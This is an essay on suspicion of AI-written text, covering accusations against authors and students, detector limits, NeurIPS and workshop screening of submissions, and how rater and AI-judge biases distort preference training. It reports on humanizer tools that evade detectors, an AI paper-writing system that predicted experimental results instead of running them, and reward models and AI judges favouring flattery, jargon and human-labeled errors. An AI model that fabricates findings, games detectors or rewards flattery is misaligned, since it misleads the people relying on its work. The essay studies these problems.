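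Jerry Falade, a chemistry doctoral student in Dallas, lost a two-book contract in July 2026 in a dispute over AI use that remains unresolved. Fourteen bidders had competed for his first crime novel, and SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) puts the deal at $2.4 million. Falade said he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. His agents said they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI, and indicated that his account had changed. SmarterArticles argues that nobody said a machine wrote the book and that Falade's only failure was a lack of proof, but KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that an editor accused him of using AI to write portions of it. A changed account is a fair reason to trust someone less, although people may also revise what they say about AI once they learn that a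 grammar checker counts.

*C'était ça ou mourir*, by the Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien, lost its place in contention for the Prix Goncourt in October 2026 over AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026) reports that Orélien gave up compiling evidence of his authorship. Days later, his publisher, Boréal, dropped him because an outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026), Boréal could not establish how AI had been used and said there might never be a definitive answer. Both reports come from a company that sells AI writing software. Metadata may show that a file passed through an AI program, but the program could have done anything from checking the spelling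 to writing a complete draft.

In November 2026, the British agent Sara O'Keefe dropped Kathryn O'Connor Mertens the same day a publisher reported that the detector Pangram had found signs of AI generation in her debut novel, *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe also began unwinding the book's deals and explained her decision in a letter to colleagues, which the newsletter The InSneider published. O'Connor Mertens had already shared eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, and two detectors had classified portions of the novel as human-written. She admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting but denies using AI to write the book. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she cites her drafts, handwritten notes and research.

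O'Keefe was right to take the flag seriously, since a flag from a very accurate detector can outweigh two passes from weaker ones. But the letter doesn't report how much of the novel Pangram flagged. A 90,000-word novel contains about 300 windows of 300 words. If each window had a one in 10,000 chance of a false flag, about 3% of human-written novels would have at least one. A single flagged window would therefore prove little, while flags on half the book would be very hard to explain as chance. The letter also doesn't mention scanning the eleven drafts in order, which could have shown whether flagged prose was there from the start or appeared suddenly in a late revision.

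Freelancers can lose work over much smaller samples. Johnston reports that a prospective client told Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it herself and believes the flags cost her the job. The client confirmed the screening but said she chose another writer for their experience and fit. Nobody has established whether McGraw wrote the sample or why she didn't get the job.

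The science writer Janelle Shane can show that a detector was wrong about her work. In late 2022, it reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from her book, which came out in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. People writing today can't use an early publication date as a defence.

### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes testimonial injustice as a wrong done to a speaker when a hearer believes them less because of prejudice. Fricker's central cases involve prejudice about social identity, such as race or gender. An honest mistake about whether to believe someone doesn't count as testimonial injustice.

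In most of these cases, the accusers didn't accept the accused's testimony that they had written the work themselves. That alone doesn't make the accusers prejudiced, because guilty people say the same thing. A denial is stronger evidence of innocence when more guilty people confess. Grady estimates that about 75% of his students admit it when they have used AI, although he can't be sure about those who deny it. Suppose the other evidence leaves an 80% chance that a student used AI, and that 75% of guilty students confess and no innocent ones do. A denial is then four times as common among innocent students as among guilty ones, and it lowers the chance of guilt to 50%. If the penalty were expulsion and only 5% of guilty students confessed, a denial would lower the chance only to 79%.

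A teacher in the second situation can doubt a denial without being prejudiced. Severe penalties therefore make a false accusation more harmful to an innocent student and also make the student's honest denial less believable. Grady's students usually have to rewrite an essay, so he has more reason to believe those who deny an accusation.

Fricker's concept fits if a teacher discounts some people's denials more than others' on the same evidence. The higher rate of reported false accusations among Black teenagers is consistent with that, but it doesn't show what happened after those teenagers denied using AI. In Kadoma and colleagues' experiment, participants did not suspect Black freelancers significantly more often than white ones, but they were not asked to judge denials. A direct test would be to show teachers the same flagged essay and the same denial under different names.

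*Do AI Detectors Work?* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) describes a possible case of testimonial injustice against a student with a disability. After a detector flagged her work, the student, named Olmsted, told her teacher and a student coordinator that she has autism spectrum disorder, which affects how she writes. It would be testimonial injustice if they had dismissed that explanation because they distrusted autistic people. But the university eventually changed the grade, with a warning that the teacher would treat another flag as plagiarism. That warning was unfair for a different reason. If her natural style had caused the first flag, it was likely to cause more, so a second flag would add little evidence against her.

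Ostovitz's case doesn't fit the concept well, because her teacher apparently never read her denial. She needed someone to hear her before her grade changed. A rule requiring a conversation before any penalty would help students like her even if no teacher were prejudiced.

### Writing to avoid suspicion

Accusations change how people write. McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, has given up the em dashes she learned to use in journalism school, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping to seem human. Ostovitz runs every assignment through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour each time. These changes don't make their work more accurate, and anyone can also remove commas from a chatbot's text.

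Records of the writing process are more useful. Olmsted began recording her screen and writing in Google Docs, which saves earlier versions. A three-hour recording of someone writing and revising is harder to fake than a missing comma, but students then have to record their screens while doing homework in case a teacher asks for proof. Records also help only if the person judging the case examines them, as O'Connor Mertens's eleven drafts show.

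Some students turn to "humanizer" programs. For *America Has a Pangram Problem* in The Atlantic, Matteo Wong tested one, Walter Writes AI, on articles written by ChatGPT and Claude. It reworded sentences and added grammatical oddities, and Pangram labelled every result as human-written. An honest student who uses such a program to avoid a false flag has let software rewrite the essay, which may break the rule the student wanted to show they had followed. Cheaters can also use the program, then cite Pangram's result in their defence.

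### What teachers lose when cheating passes

Wong interviewed a teacher at a public high school in New York City who had run students' papers through Pangram. The results were "100 percent human", but he still didn't believe them. He knew what the students could normally do, and some had used AI to cheat before. If he accuses a student on circumstantial evidence, the student will either fail or, if cleared, be resentful. If he says nothing, a student who did no work gets the same grade as one who did.

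That second outcome also harms people. The student doesn't learn to write, honest classmates lose out when grades decide prizes or university places, and a qualification becomes less informative about everyone who holds it. Teachers also have good reason to think cheating is common. A review that Topaz and Bahl cite found that the share of students who admitted cheating in online exams rose from 29.9% before the pandemic to 54.7% during it, and such surveys probably undercount cheating.

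How sure a teacher should be before acting depends on the harm of each mistake. If p is the chance that the student cheated, W the harm of wrongly punishing an innocent student and M the harm of letting a guilty one pass, punishment does less harm on average than doing nothing when

p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful failing grade is 19 times as bad as a missed case of cheating, a teacher should be at least 95% sure of cheating before failing a student. A private conversation does an innocent student much less harm. If having that conversation with an innocent student were only as bad as missing a case of cheating, 50% would be enough, which is also Grady's cut-off for looking further. This difference in thresholds can justify using a detector to decide whom to talk to while refusing to punish anyone on its result alone. Turnitin gives schools the same advice, and a paying district near Miami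 told NPR that it uses the software for conversation and feedback, not for grading.

Editors have an easier option than teachers because they can reject a text without giving a reason. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, temporarily stopped accepting submissions in February 2023 after the monthly number doubled from about 1,100 in 2021. Clarke told Johnston that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." This protects a writer's reputation, but a wrongly suspected writer still loses the sale and may never learn why. Teachers have to give students a grade, and students are entitled to know the reason for it.

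Schools can avoid some of these disputes by changing the assignment. Gaba and De Cristofaro recommend assessing the writing process, so that everyone hands in drafts and no student has to produce them under suspicion. Some schools are returning to supervised exams. At Princeton, the number of scheduled take-home finals fell from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 a year later. Teachers who supervise an exam have much less need to guess from the prose who wrote an answer, but a three-hour exam can't test whether a student can research an essay for two weeks and improve it in revision.

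## Screening for AI style in scientific peer review

A scientific conference can't supervise its authors while they write, and receives only finished papers, which volunteer reviewers read and score. The organisers can also desk-reject a paper, or turn it down before any reviewer sees it. In 2026, the organisers of two machine-learning events screened submissions with the same detector, Pangram. A high score could get a paper rejected at one event but only led an organiser to read it at the other.

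### Rejection by score at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new experiments. For 2026, the track's chairs required authors to write their papers themselves, use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes", and declare how they had used it. NeurIPS reports that 42.7% of about 970 submissions nevertheless scored 90% or more when screened for AI text, compared with 11.9% the year before.

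Because Pangram's default windows can hide human passages, the chairs based their decisions on windows of about 100 words. This cut the number of papers scoring 90% or more from 414 to roughly 123, or 12.7% of papers. The change protected authors who had used AI lightly, but three of the chairs' ten ChatGPT-written test papers now scored below 90%.

| Pangram score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
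|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above 80%, or had another paper desk-rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The author denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors proved compliance | 123 |

The chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%) with no ordinary right of appeal and asked authors for proof on another 123. Those 123 also make up 12.7% of submissions, but they are not the papers that scored 90% or more.

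As a control, the chairs scanned 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None scored as high as 50%, so it is very unlikely that many of the rejected papers were written without AI. To test whether Pangram flags the copy-editing that the rule allowed, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 alter it in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the uses they considered permissible, and it flagged the clearly impermissible ones, such as writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. When GPT-5.5 completed a passage that was at least 80% human-written, Pangram never flagged the result.

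Ten passages are very few, since a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of permissible edits would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on a similar rule for reviewers, who may often use AI to polish a review but not to write it. All five misclassified some of the polished reviews. The chairs' decisions were probably more reliable than those classifications, because a whole paper gives a detector much more text than a review does and the NeurIPS thresholds were high.

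### The chairs' argument and its limits

The chairs accept that an author could use AI only to rephrase their own ideas and then check every line, but they object that a reader can't tell whether the author did this. They argue that submitting AI text "externalises the cost of verifying that work" to reviewers. They also think it would be wrong to burden the research community with drawing finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible users.

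This is a good argument for a rule. If each paper needs three reviews, rejecting 178 papers spared reviewers 534 reports. But it doesn't show that the rejected papers were wrong. The chairs do not report having anyone assess the papers' arguments, so some of the rejected papers may have been among the best submissions.

A rejected author could also complain about how the chairs treated co-authors. When a paper scored 85%, its authors normally got a chance to provide proof. They lost that chance if any one of them had another paper desk-rejected, even if the rest had nothing to do with that other paper.

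Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on a statistics blog, works out when a flag alone should be enough for rejection. The model assumes that a conference wants to keep out authors who let AI do much of their thinking, but not those who develop their own ideas and have AI write them up. Pangram flags both groups and almost nobody else, so

P(AI did the thinking | flag) ≈ T / (T + W),

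where T is the share of authors who let AI do the thinking and W the share who only let it do the writing. If T is 40% and W is 20%, the chance is about two-thirds. Suppose that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting an unacceptable one through. By the same rule as for a teacher deciding whether to punish a student, the conference should reject only if the chance is above 2/3, so these numbers put it exactly on the boundary. If W rises to 25%, the chance falls to 62% and a flag is no longer enough. It is also not enough if a wrongful rejection is three times as bad as a missed one, because the threshold then rises to 75%.

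Jessica made these numbers up, and nobody seems to know the real ones. NeurIPS could decide whether authors broke its rule without them, because the rule covered both groups. The real numbers do matter for judging the chairs' reasons for the rule. Someone who thinks most flagged authors had carefully checked their own ideas should find it too harsh, however accurate Pangram is. Jessica doubts that discouraging AI writing currently harms science as much as reviewing large numbers of questionable papers does.

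### Flags as a reason to read

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop covers research into how neural networks work internally. It received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026. Its chairs, all specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what the paper claimed to contribute.

Two automated screens ran before review. One flagged abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated, and the other checked every bibliography for fabricated references. A chair then examined each flagged paper and rejected it only if the abstract was incomprehensible or the citations were egregiously fabricated. In total, 59 papers (7.4%) were desk-rejected.

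At the workshop, a false flag meant extra reading for a chair, while at NeurIPS it could lead to a paper's rejection. Workshop authors could also dispute the reason for a rejection by explaining the abstract or producing the cited work, and nobody had to establish who wrote the text. This is the best use of the AI-style heuristic in peer review, because people use it only to choose where to look first.

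The process isn't perfectly even-handed, because the style screen sent a chair only AI-sounding abstracts, and an equally incomprehensible abstract by a person could have gone through to the reviewers. The chair also presumably knew why a paper had been flagged and may have had less patience with it. Mixing in some unflagged abstracts without identifying them would have shown whether that happened.

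The workshop also saved its reviewers less work, because many AI-generated papers passed both screens. Reviewers often complained about spending time on them. A conference that wants to avoid this has to accept some wrongful rejections or find more people to read flagged papers.

Others who screen papers also favour a human check. Reiter (2026), in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity*, calls it bad practice to desk-reject a paper as machine-written purely because a detector flagged it, and says that people check all such cases by hand. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) states in its title a policy much like the workshop's. Munger had received three largely or substantially AI-generated articles to review in two months. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, and the disclosures were missing or incomplete, but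 the editors said they would do nothing about it. Asked how he knows that AI wrote the articles, Munger answers, "I can tell". He may be right, but an editor can reject an article for its faults without relying on Munger's ability to recognise AI writing.

### Asking authors for proof

Authors whose NeurIPS papers were among the 123 borderline cases had until 15 June, about two weeks after the announcement, to produce an audit trail. They had to share an online document with its version history and identify the version from before they used AI, the one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the one they submitted. They then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a person had checked its text. The chairs would also consider other evidence if authors gave good reasons for it.

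This comes closer to the chairs' real concern than a Pangram score does, because it is about whose ideas the paper contains and whether anyone checked the wording. But the published rule had asked authors only to declare their AI use, not to keep earlier versions. An honest author might therefore have had little to show, and a cheat could fake a draft history, as in schools. The chairs expect audit trails to become standard, which would be fairer because authors would at least know in advance what to keep.

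An editor can also talk to the authors. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the study of polished reviews, is an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. In August 2026 he picked ten papers due for desk rejection and invited their authors to a call. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that one author withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the appointment. Shah asked the other seven what problem their paper addressed, what its symbols meant and what it claimed to have found, then asked about details of the theory and experiments. Three couldn't answer even the basic questions, and all ten papers were still rejected.

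These papers were already heading for rejection, so the trial doesn't show how many authors in general would fail. A call also can't establish who wrote the words, because an author can study a chatbot's paper beforehand. But it does test whether someone understands the paper and can answer for it. An author who had AI write up their own ideas should pass easily, which no detector of AI prose can guarantee. The drawback is time, since half-hour calls about the 123 borderline NeurIPS papers would have taken about 60 hours.

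### How AI-styled papers fare with reviewers

After the workshop, its chairs ran every paper and review through Pangram. Heavily AI-generated papers were accepted much less often than papers that read as human-written. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, the ones chosen as the best, had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated.

As with the publication rates that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, this could mean that the AI-styled papers were weaker or that reviewers disliked how they read. Careful authors may also edit AI text so thoroughly that Pangram classifies their papers as human-written. An acceptance rate can't separate these explanations, because everyone who decided on acceptance had seen the prose.

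By 2026, Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the reviews and the entire text of 17%. Heavily AI-generated papers got a mean recommendation of 3.82 from AI-generated reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. For the 24 such papers that the chairs found with both kinds of review, recommendations were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-generated reviews.

The paired comparison rules out the explanation that the AI-generated reviews covered better papers. The chairs didn't report the same comparison for human-written papers, so the gap could mean that AI reviewers favour AI writing or that they are generous to everyone.

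Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined this in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large conferences. They estimated AI use from vocabulary and counted a text as AI-assisted if its estimated AI share exceeded 15%. At ICLR, which also publishes rejected papers, the average ratings for 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
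|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. This apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers shrank when Sharma and colleagues compared only reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The increases were then 0.24 and 0.34, and the remaining difference of 0.10 was not quite statistically significant.

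Their explanation is that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient toward weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and 2.2% of those rated 8 or higher. Among accepted papers, the apparent favouritism was no longer significant.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write complete reviews. It scored almost every paper between 6 and 7 regardless of quality, so the weakest papers gained the most. The workshop reviews classed as AI-generated were those Pangram had flagged as AI throughout, so they were probably more like GPT-4o's reviews than like a person's review with some AI help. That would explain much of the 1.38-point gap without any preference for AI prose.

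Whether human reviewers are unfair to AI-assisted papers is harder to settle. Among papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, other human reviewers scored the AI-assisted ones about a point below the rest. Among papers rated 8 or higher, there was almost no penalty. If reviewers disliked the style itself, they should mark down strong papers too, so this is some evidence that the penalized papers were weaker. But if the separate reviewer also disliked the style, a good paper could have ended up in the low group, and sorting papers by that reviewer's ratings would not reveal the mistake.

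### What reviewers believe about authorship

In *The Great AI Witch Hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 17 reviewers each read two abstracts in three versions: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini, and a version Gemini generated from other parts of the paper. The participants had reviewed for leading conferences on human–computer interaction, and all had encountered or suspected undisclosed AI use in a submission.

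On a scale from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI), they rated the originals 4.44 on average and the generated versions 5.12, which was not a significant difference. The chatbot's paraphrases seemed the most human, with an average of 2.74. Like the students in Vermont, they gave conflicting reasons. Some took long, convoluted sentences as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a person.

This study is at most indirect evidence that reviewers trust suspected papers less, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. Ratings of accuracy, reliability, honesty, clarity and persuasiveness did not differ significantly among the three versions in the main comparison. In a further analysis, reviewers rated the paraphrases as more honest than the originals. The paraphrases were also the least suspected, so suspicion may have lowered trust, but they may also have been better written. Hadan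 and colleagues don't report whether individual reviewers gave lower trust ratings to the texts they suspected more. The study by Akpinar and colleagues is better evidence, though also small, because it assigned readers at random, and those who had to guess who wrote an abstract trusted even human-written abstracts less.

AI wording doesn't seem to hurt an abstract's chance of acceptance much once a person has revised it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors edited abstracts after learning whether a person or AI had written them. Reviewers accepted 73.6% of the edited human abstracts and 77.3% of the edited AI ones, not a significant difference.

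### AI reviewers and wording

Some conferences are considering AI reviewers to cope with the large number of submissions. These reviewers wouldn't get tired of chatbot prose, but they can favor machine-written papers over human ones. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) matched 100 human papers submitted to ICLR with machine-written papers on the same topics. Three AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5, scored the machine papers 0.14 to 0.33 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. The system that wrote those papers had predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the reviewers favored papers with invented findings.

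Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then compared the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the machine paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine paper in 10 (33.3%), with three ties. This is weak evidence that people prefer the human papers, but it suggests that they don't share the AI reviewers' strong preference for the machine ones.

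Li and colleagues also had a language model polish human-written papers without changing their content. Papers that had averaged 5.69 scored an average of 5.94 after the model polished 40% of their text, just below the acceptance threshold of 6. The same polishing could have led the NeurIPS track to reject a paper.

In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test which kinds of wording matter. They took 504 ICLR papers, half of them accepted, and told Claude Opus 5 to write a confident and a cautious version of each without changing the evidence or the scope of the claims. The model also wrote versions with features typical of native and non-native English. Six AI reviewers then scored the versions separately.

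All six models preferred the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 21.0% of the papers only when they sounded confident and 2.8% only when they sounded cautious. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 5.6% and 1.0%. Those for Gemini 3.5 Flash were 15.1% and 10.1%, but its scores varied so much when it reviewed an identical paper twice that many of those reversals were probably due to chance. Native or non-native style made little difference to any of the models.

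Claude wrote both versions of each paper, so its authorship can't explain the gap. The cautious versions were rather extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions such as "may" or "appears to" per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly above them, so most of the effect is a penalty for hedging. The results were the same in each version, though a reviewer could reasonably read heavy hedging as a sign that the authors doubt their own results.

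## How the heuristic distorts human feedback on AI models

Developers use people's ratings to train their models, so a rater who dislikes AI style can affect every answer a model gives afterwards, whereas a reviewer with the same dislike affects only the papers they review.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the standard process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in roughly these stages.

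1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The records of their choices are the preference data.
2. The developer trains a reward model on this data to predict which answers people will prefer.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The reward model stands in for the raters in the last stage, when the chatbot produces far more answers than people could read. It gives each answer a single score, s. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts two scores into the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B:

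P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))).

Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as likely as possible.

Preference data record which answer raters chose but usually not why. If raters prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to give points for length as well as correctness.

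### What a penalty for sounding like AI would do

Suppose an accurate answer scores 1 point higher than an inaccurate one for accuracy but loses 1.5 points for sounding more like a chatbot. Its total is half a point lower, so it wins 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 38% of comparisons, instead of the 73% it would win on accuracy alone. If the model can give only these two kinds of answer, training makes the inaccurate, more human-sounding kind more common.

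Most models can also give accurate answers that sound human, and these would score highest. In theory, this kind of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by exp(s/β), then rescales the shares to total 100%. The developer uses β to set how strongly the model is held to its earlier behaviour. The table uses β = 1 and a made-up model whose accurate answers mostly sound like AI.

| Kind of answer | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
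|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, sounds human | 1 | 10% | 29% |
| Accurate, sounds like AI | −0.5 | 40% | 26% |
| Inaccurate, sounds human | 0 | 40% | 43% |
| Inaccurate, sounds like AI | −1.5 | 10% | 2% |

Accurate answers rise from 50% to 55% of the total, but they would have reached 73% without the style penalty. Human-sounding answers rise from 50% to 72%. The penalty makes the gain in accuracy smaller because accuracy and style are linked in this model's answers. If each of the four combinations of accuracy and style had started at 25%, accurate answers would have reached 73% with or without the penalty.

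Raters usually compare two answers, and they know that both come from models. If a general dislike of AI leads them to take the same number of points off both, the difference between the scores stays the same. The penalty changes the outcome only when one answer seems more machine-made than the other.

### How raters respond to supposed authorship

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment on raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare human and AI texts of three kinds: Wikipedia introductions and rephrased versions of them, news summaries, and arguments about controversial topics. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. Some workers saw no labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

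Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts. When asked which text a person had written, they were wrong 43% to 50% of the time. With labels, they preferred whichever text was labeled "Human Generated". The paper's figure of "over 30%" for this preference is a relative increase. For the rephrased introductions, the share choosing the human text rose 16 percentage points, from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with correct ones.

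In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) ran a similar experiment on people and AI models, using the same texts for both. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. For five of the styles, each of 556 people chose which of the two passages matched the style better, and 13 AI models made the same comparisons. The researchers again showed the passages with no labels, true labels or reversed labels, and assigned people to these conditions at random.

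The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text. The last column converts the difference between true and reversed labels into points on the Bradley–Terry scale and halves it, because reversing the labels both removes the human label from one text and adds it to the other.

| Who judged what | No label | True labels | Reversed labels | Advantage of a human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
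| Workers, rephrased introductions (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 0.69 |
| Workers, summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 0.81 |
| Workers, arguments (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 0.67 |
| People, literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 0.28 |
| AI models, literary styles (Haverals and Martin) | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 0.72 |

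Haverals and Martin define the bias as the difference between the results with reversed labels and those with true labels, which was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the AI models. Labeling AI texts truthfully, rather than leaving them unlabeled, lowered their results by 7.5 points with people and 19.6 with the models.

The true labels also named Queneau and the translator, Barbara Wright, so people may have been deferring to a famous author. The researchers tested this on the AI models by crediting "an award-winning AI", and then by using the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias stayed about the same size. They did not repeat these tests with people, so part of the 13.7 points may reflect Queneau's reputation.

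All of these advantages are smaller than the 1.5-point penalty in the worked example. An accurate answer with a 1-point lead would still win 55% to 67% of comparisons after losing 0.28 to 0.81 points. Penalties of this size would reverse the result only when the better answer had a small lead. They also come from explicit labels, and a rater who only suspects that one answer is more machine-like may react less strongly.

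### Bias in AI judges

Developers often replace human raters with AI judges, which are language models that score or compare texts. A single judge may score millions of answers, so its bias can affect more answers than one person's bias can. The labels biased all 13 models in Haverals and Martin's first study more than they biased the average person.

GPT-4 had written every AI passage in that study, so the researchers then tested 14 models as both writers and judges. Each model wrote a version of the 30 exercises and judged the versions by all 14. In almost 17,600 judgments, the models chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with reversed labels. The difference between the last two figures, 25.8 points, measures the bias towards the human label, which every judge showed on average. Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, it ranged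 from 70 points in favour of the human label to 6.7 points against it.

Judging style is largely a matter of taste, but one exercise had a rule anyone could check, a ban on the letter "e". Wright's translation obeyed it, while GPT-4's version broke it nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. When the labels were reversed, 6 of 33 did, so the false human label didn't help it. Among the AI judges, reversing the labels raised its share from 11 of 38 choices to 23 of 36. One AI judge wrongly praised it for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'".

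The numbers are small, and the AI choices include repeated runs of the same 13 models. Still, the exercise shows that AI judges can excuse a plain error when the answer is labeled as a person's work. A judge that does this during training would reward an inaccurate answer because of its label.

The judges' explanations changed with the labels too. One judge who saw the true labels praised Wright's Cockney version for its "extensive phonetic representation", while another who saw reversed labels called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". In the larger study, the judges chose a different passage in 32.5% of cases when the labels were reversed. Some of these changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, since judges in the first study sometimes changed their minds when they repeated an identical comparison. But when an argument moved from one passage to the other, it moved to the one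 labeled human at least 85% of the time, which chance can't explain. A developer who reads a judge's explanation may therefore find a sensible argument about style and no sign that the label mattered.

Haverals and Martin suggest that preference training taught the models to defer to people, and that the models also learned from human writing that criticises AI, but the researchers did not test either idea. Developers can avoid the problem by removing authorship labels before the judge sees the answers.

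Without labels, however, AI judges can favour machine writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed a section from each of a set of high-quality papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of similar length. When the same two models compared the replacements with the originals, they preferred the machine version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge used a checklist that GPT-5.6 had written, the machine version won every time.

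Li and colleagues assume that the expert's section is better, which is reasonable on average but may not be true of every section. They also found a fault in the checklists, which gave points for covering a list of the paper's claims and results. A machine-written introduction that summarised the whole paper therefore scored higher than a human one that deliberately left things out.

### Reward models that favour the AI-like style

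The opposite distortion has better evidence from real reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five habits that readers often associate with chatbots: excessive length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each habit, the researchers used GPT-4o to make 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in how strongly they showed it. One answer might say that exercise lowers blood pressure, and the other that it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

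Averaged over the five habits, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, more than half the time. They disagreed much less on lists, because people usually preferred the lists too. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The 39.4% applies to pairs that the researchers built to isolate these habits, so reward models probably agree with people more often when one answer is clearly better. A majority of three people also only roughly reflects what people in general prefer, so even a perfect reward model would sometimes disagree with it.

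Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Yet in the constructed pairs, people tended to reject the answer with more jargon, while the reward models tended to choose it. The models seem to have learned a weak pattern in the data and applied it where people would not. In ordinary answers, jargon may often come with real expertise, so a rater can choose such an answer without liking the jargon.

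The researchers then trained the reward models further on examples in which a padded or vague answer was marked as the worse one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 to 5 points for lists and flattery, where the correction went too far. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models choose the better answer, hardly changed.

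### How both distortions can exist

Reward models can give higher scores to AI-like prose even though people mark down text they believe a machine wrote. This can happen because a rater who isn't thinking about authorship may see headings and a long list of points as signs of thoroughness, but mark the same answer down once the headings make them suspect that a chatbot wrote it. Both the workers and the readers of Queneau slightly preferred the AI text when it had no label, and preferred it less when a label identified it as AI.

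Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one is padded. The padding adds 0.6 points to that answer's score, but raters who think it sounds like AI also subtract 1.5. The padded answer then wins 65% of comparisons by unsuspecting raters and 29% by suspicious ones. It wins most comparisons overall if fewer than about 41% of raters are suspicious. A dataset could therefore favour padding at first and penalise it later, as more raters come to associate padding with chatbots.

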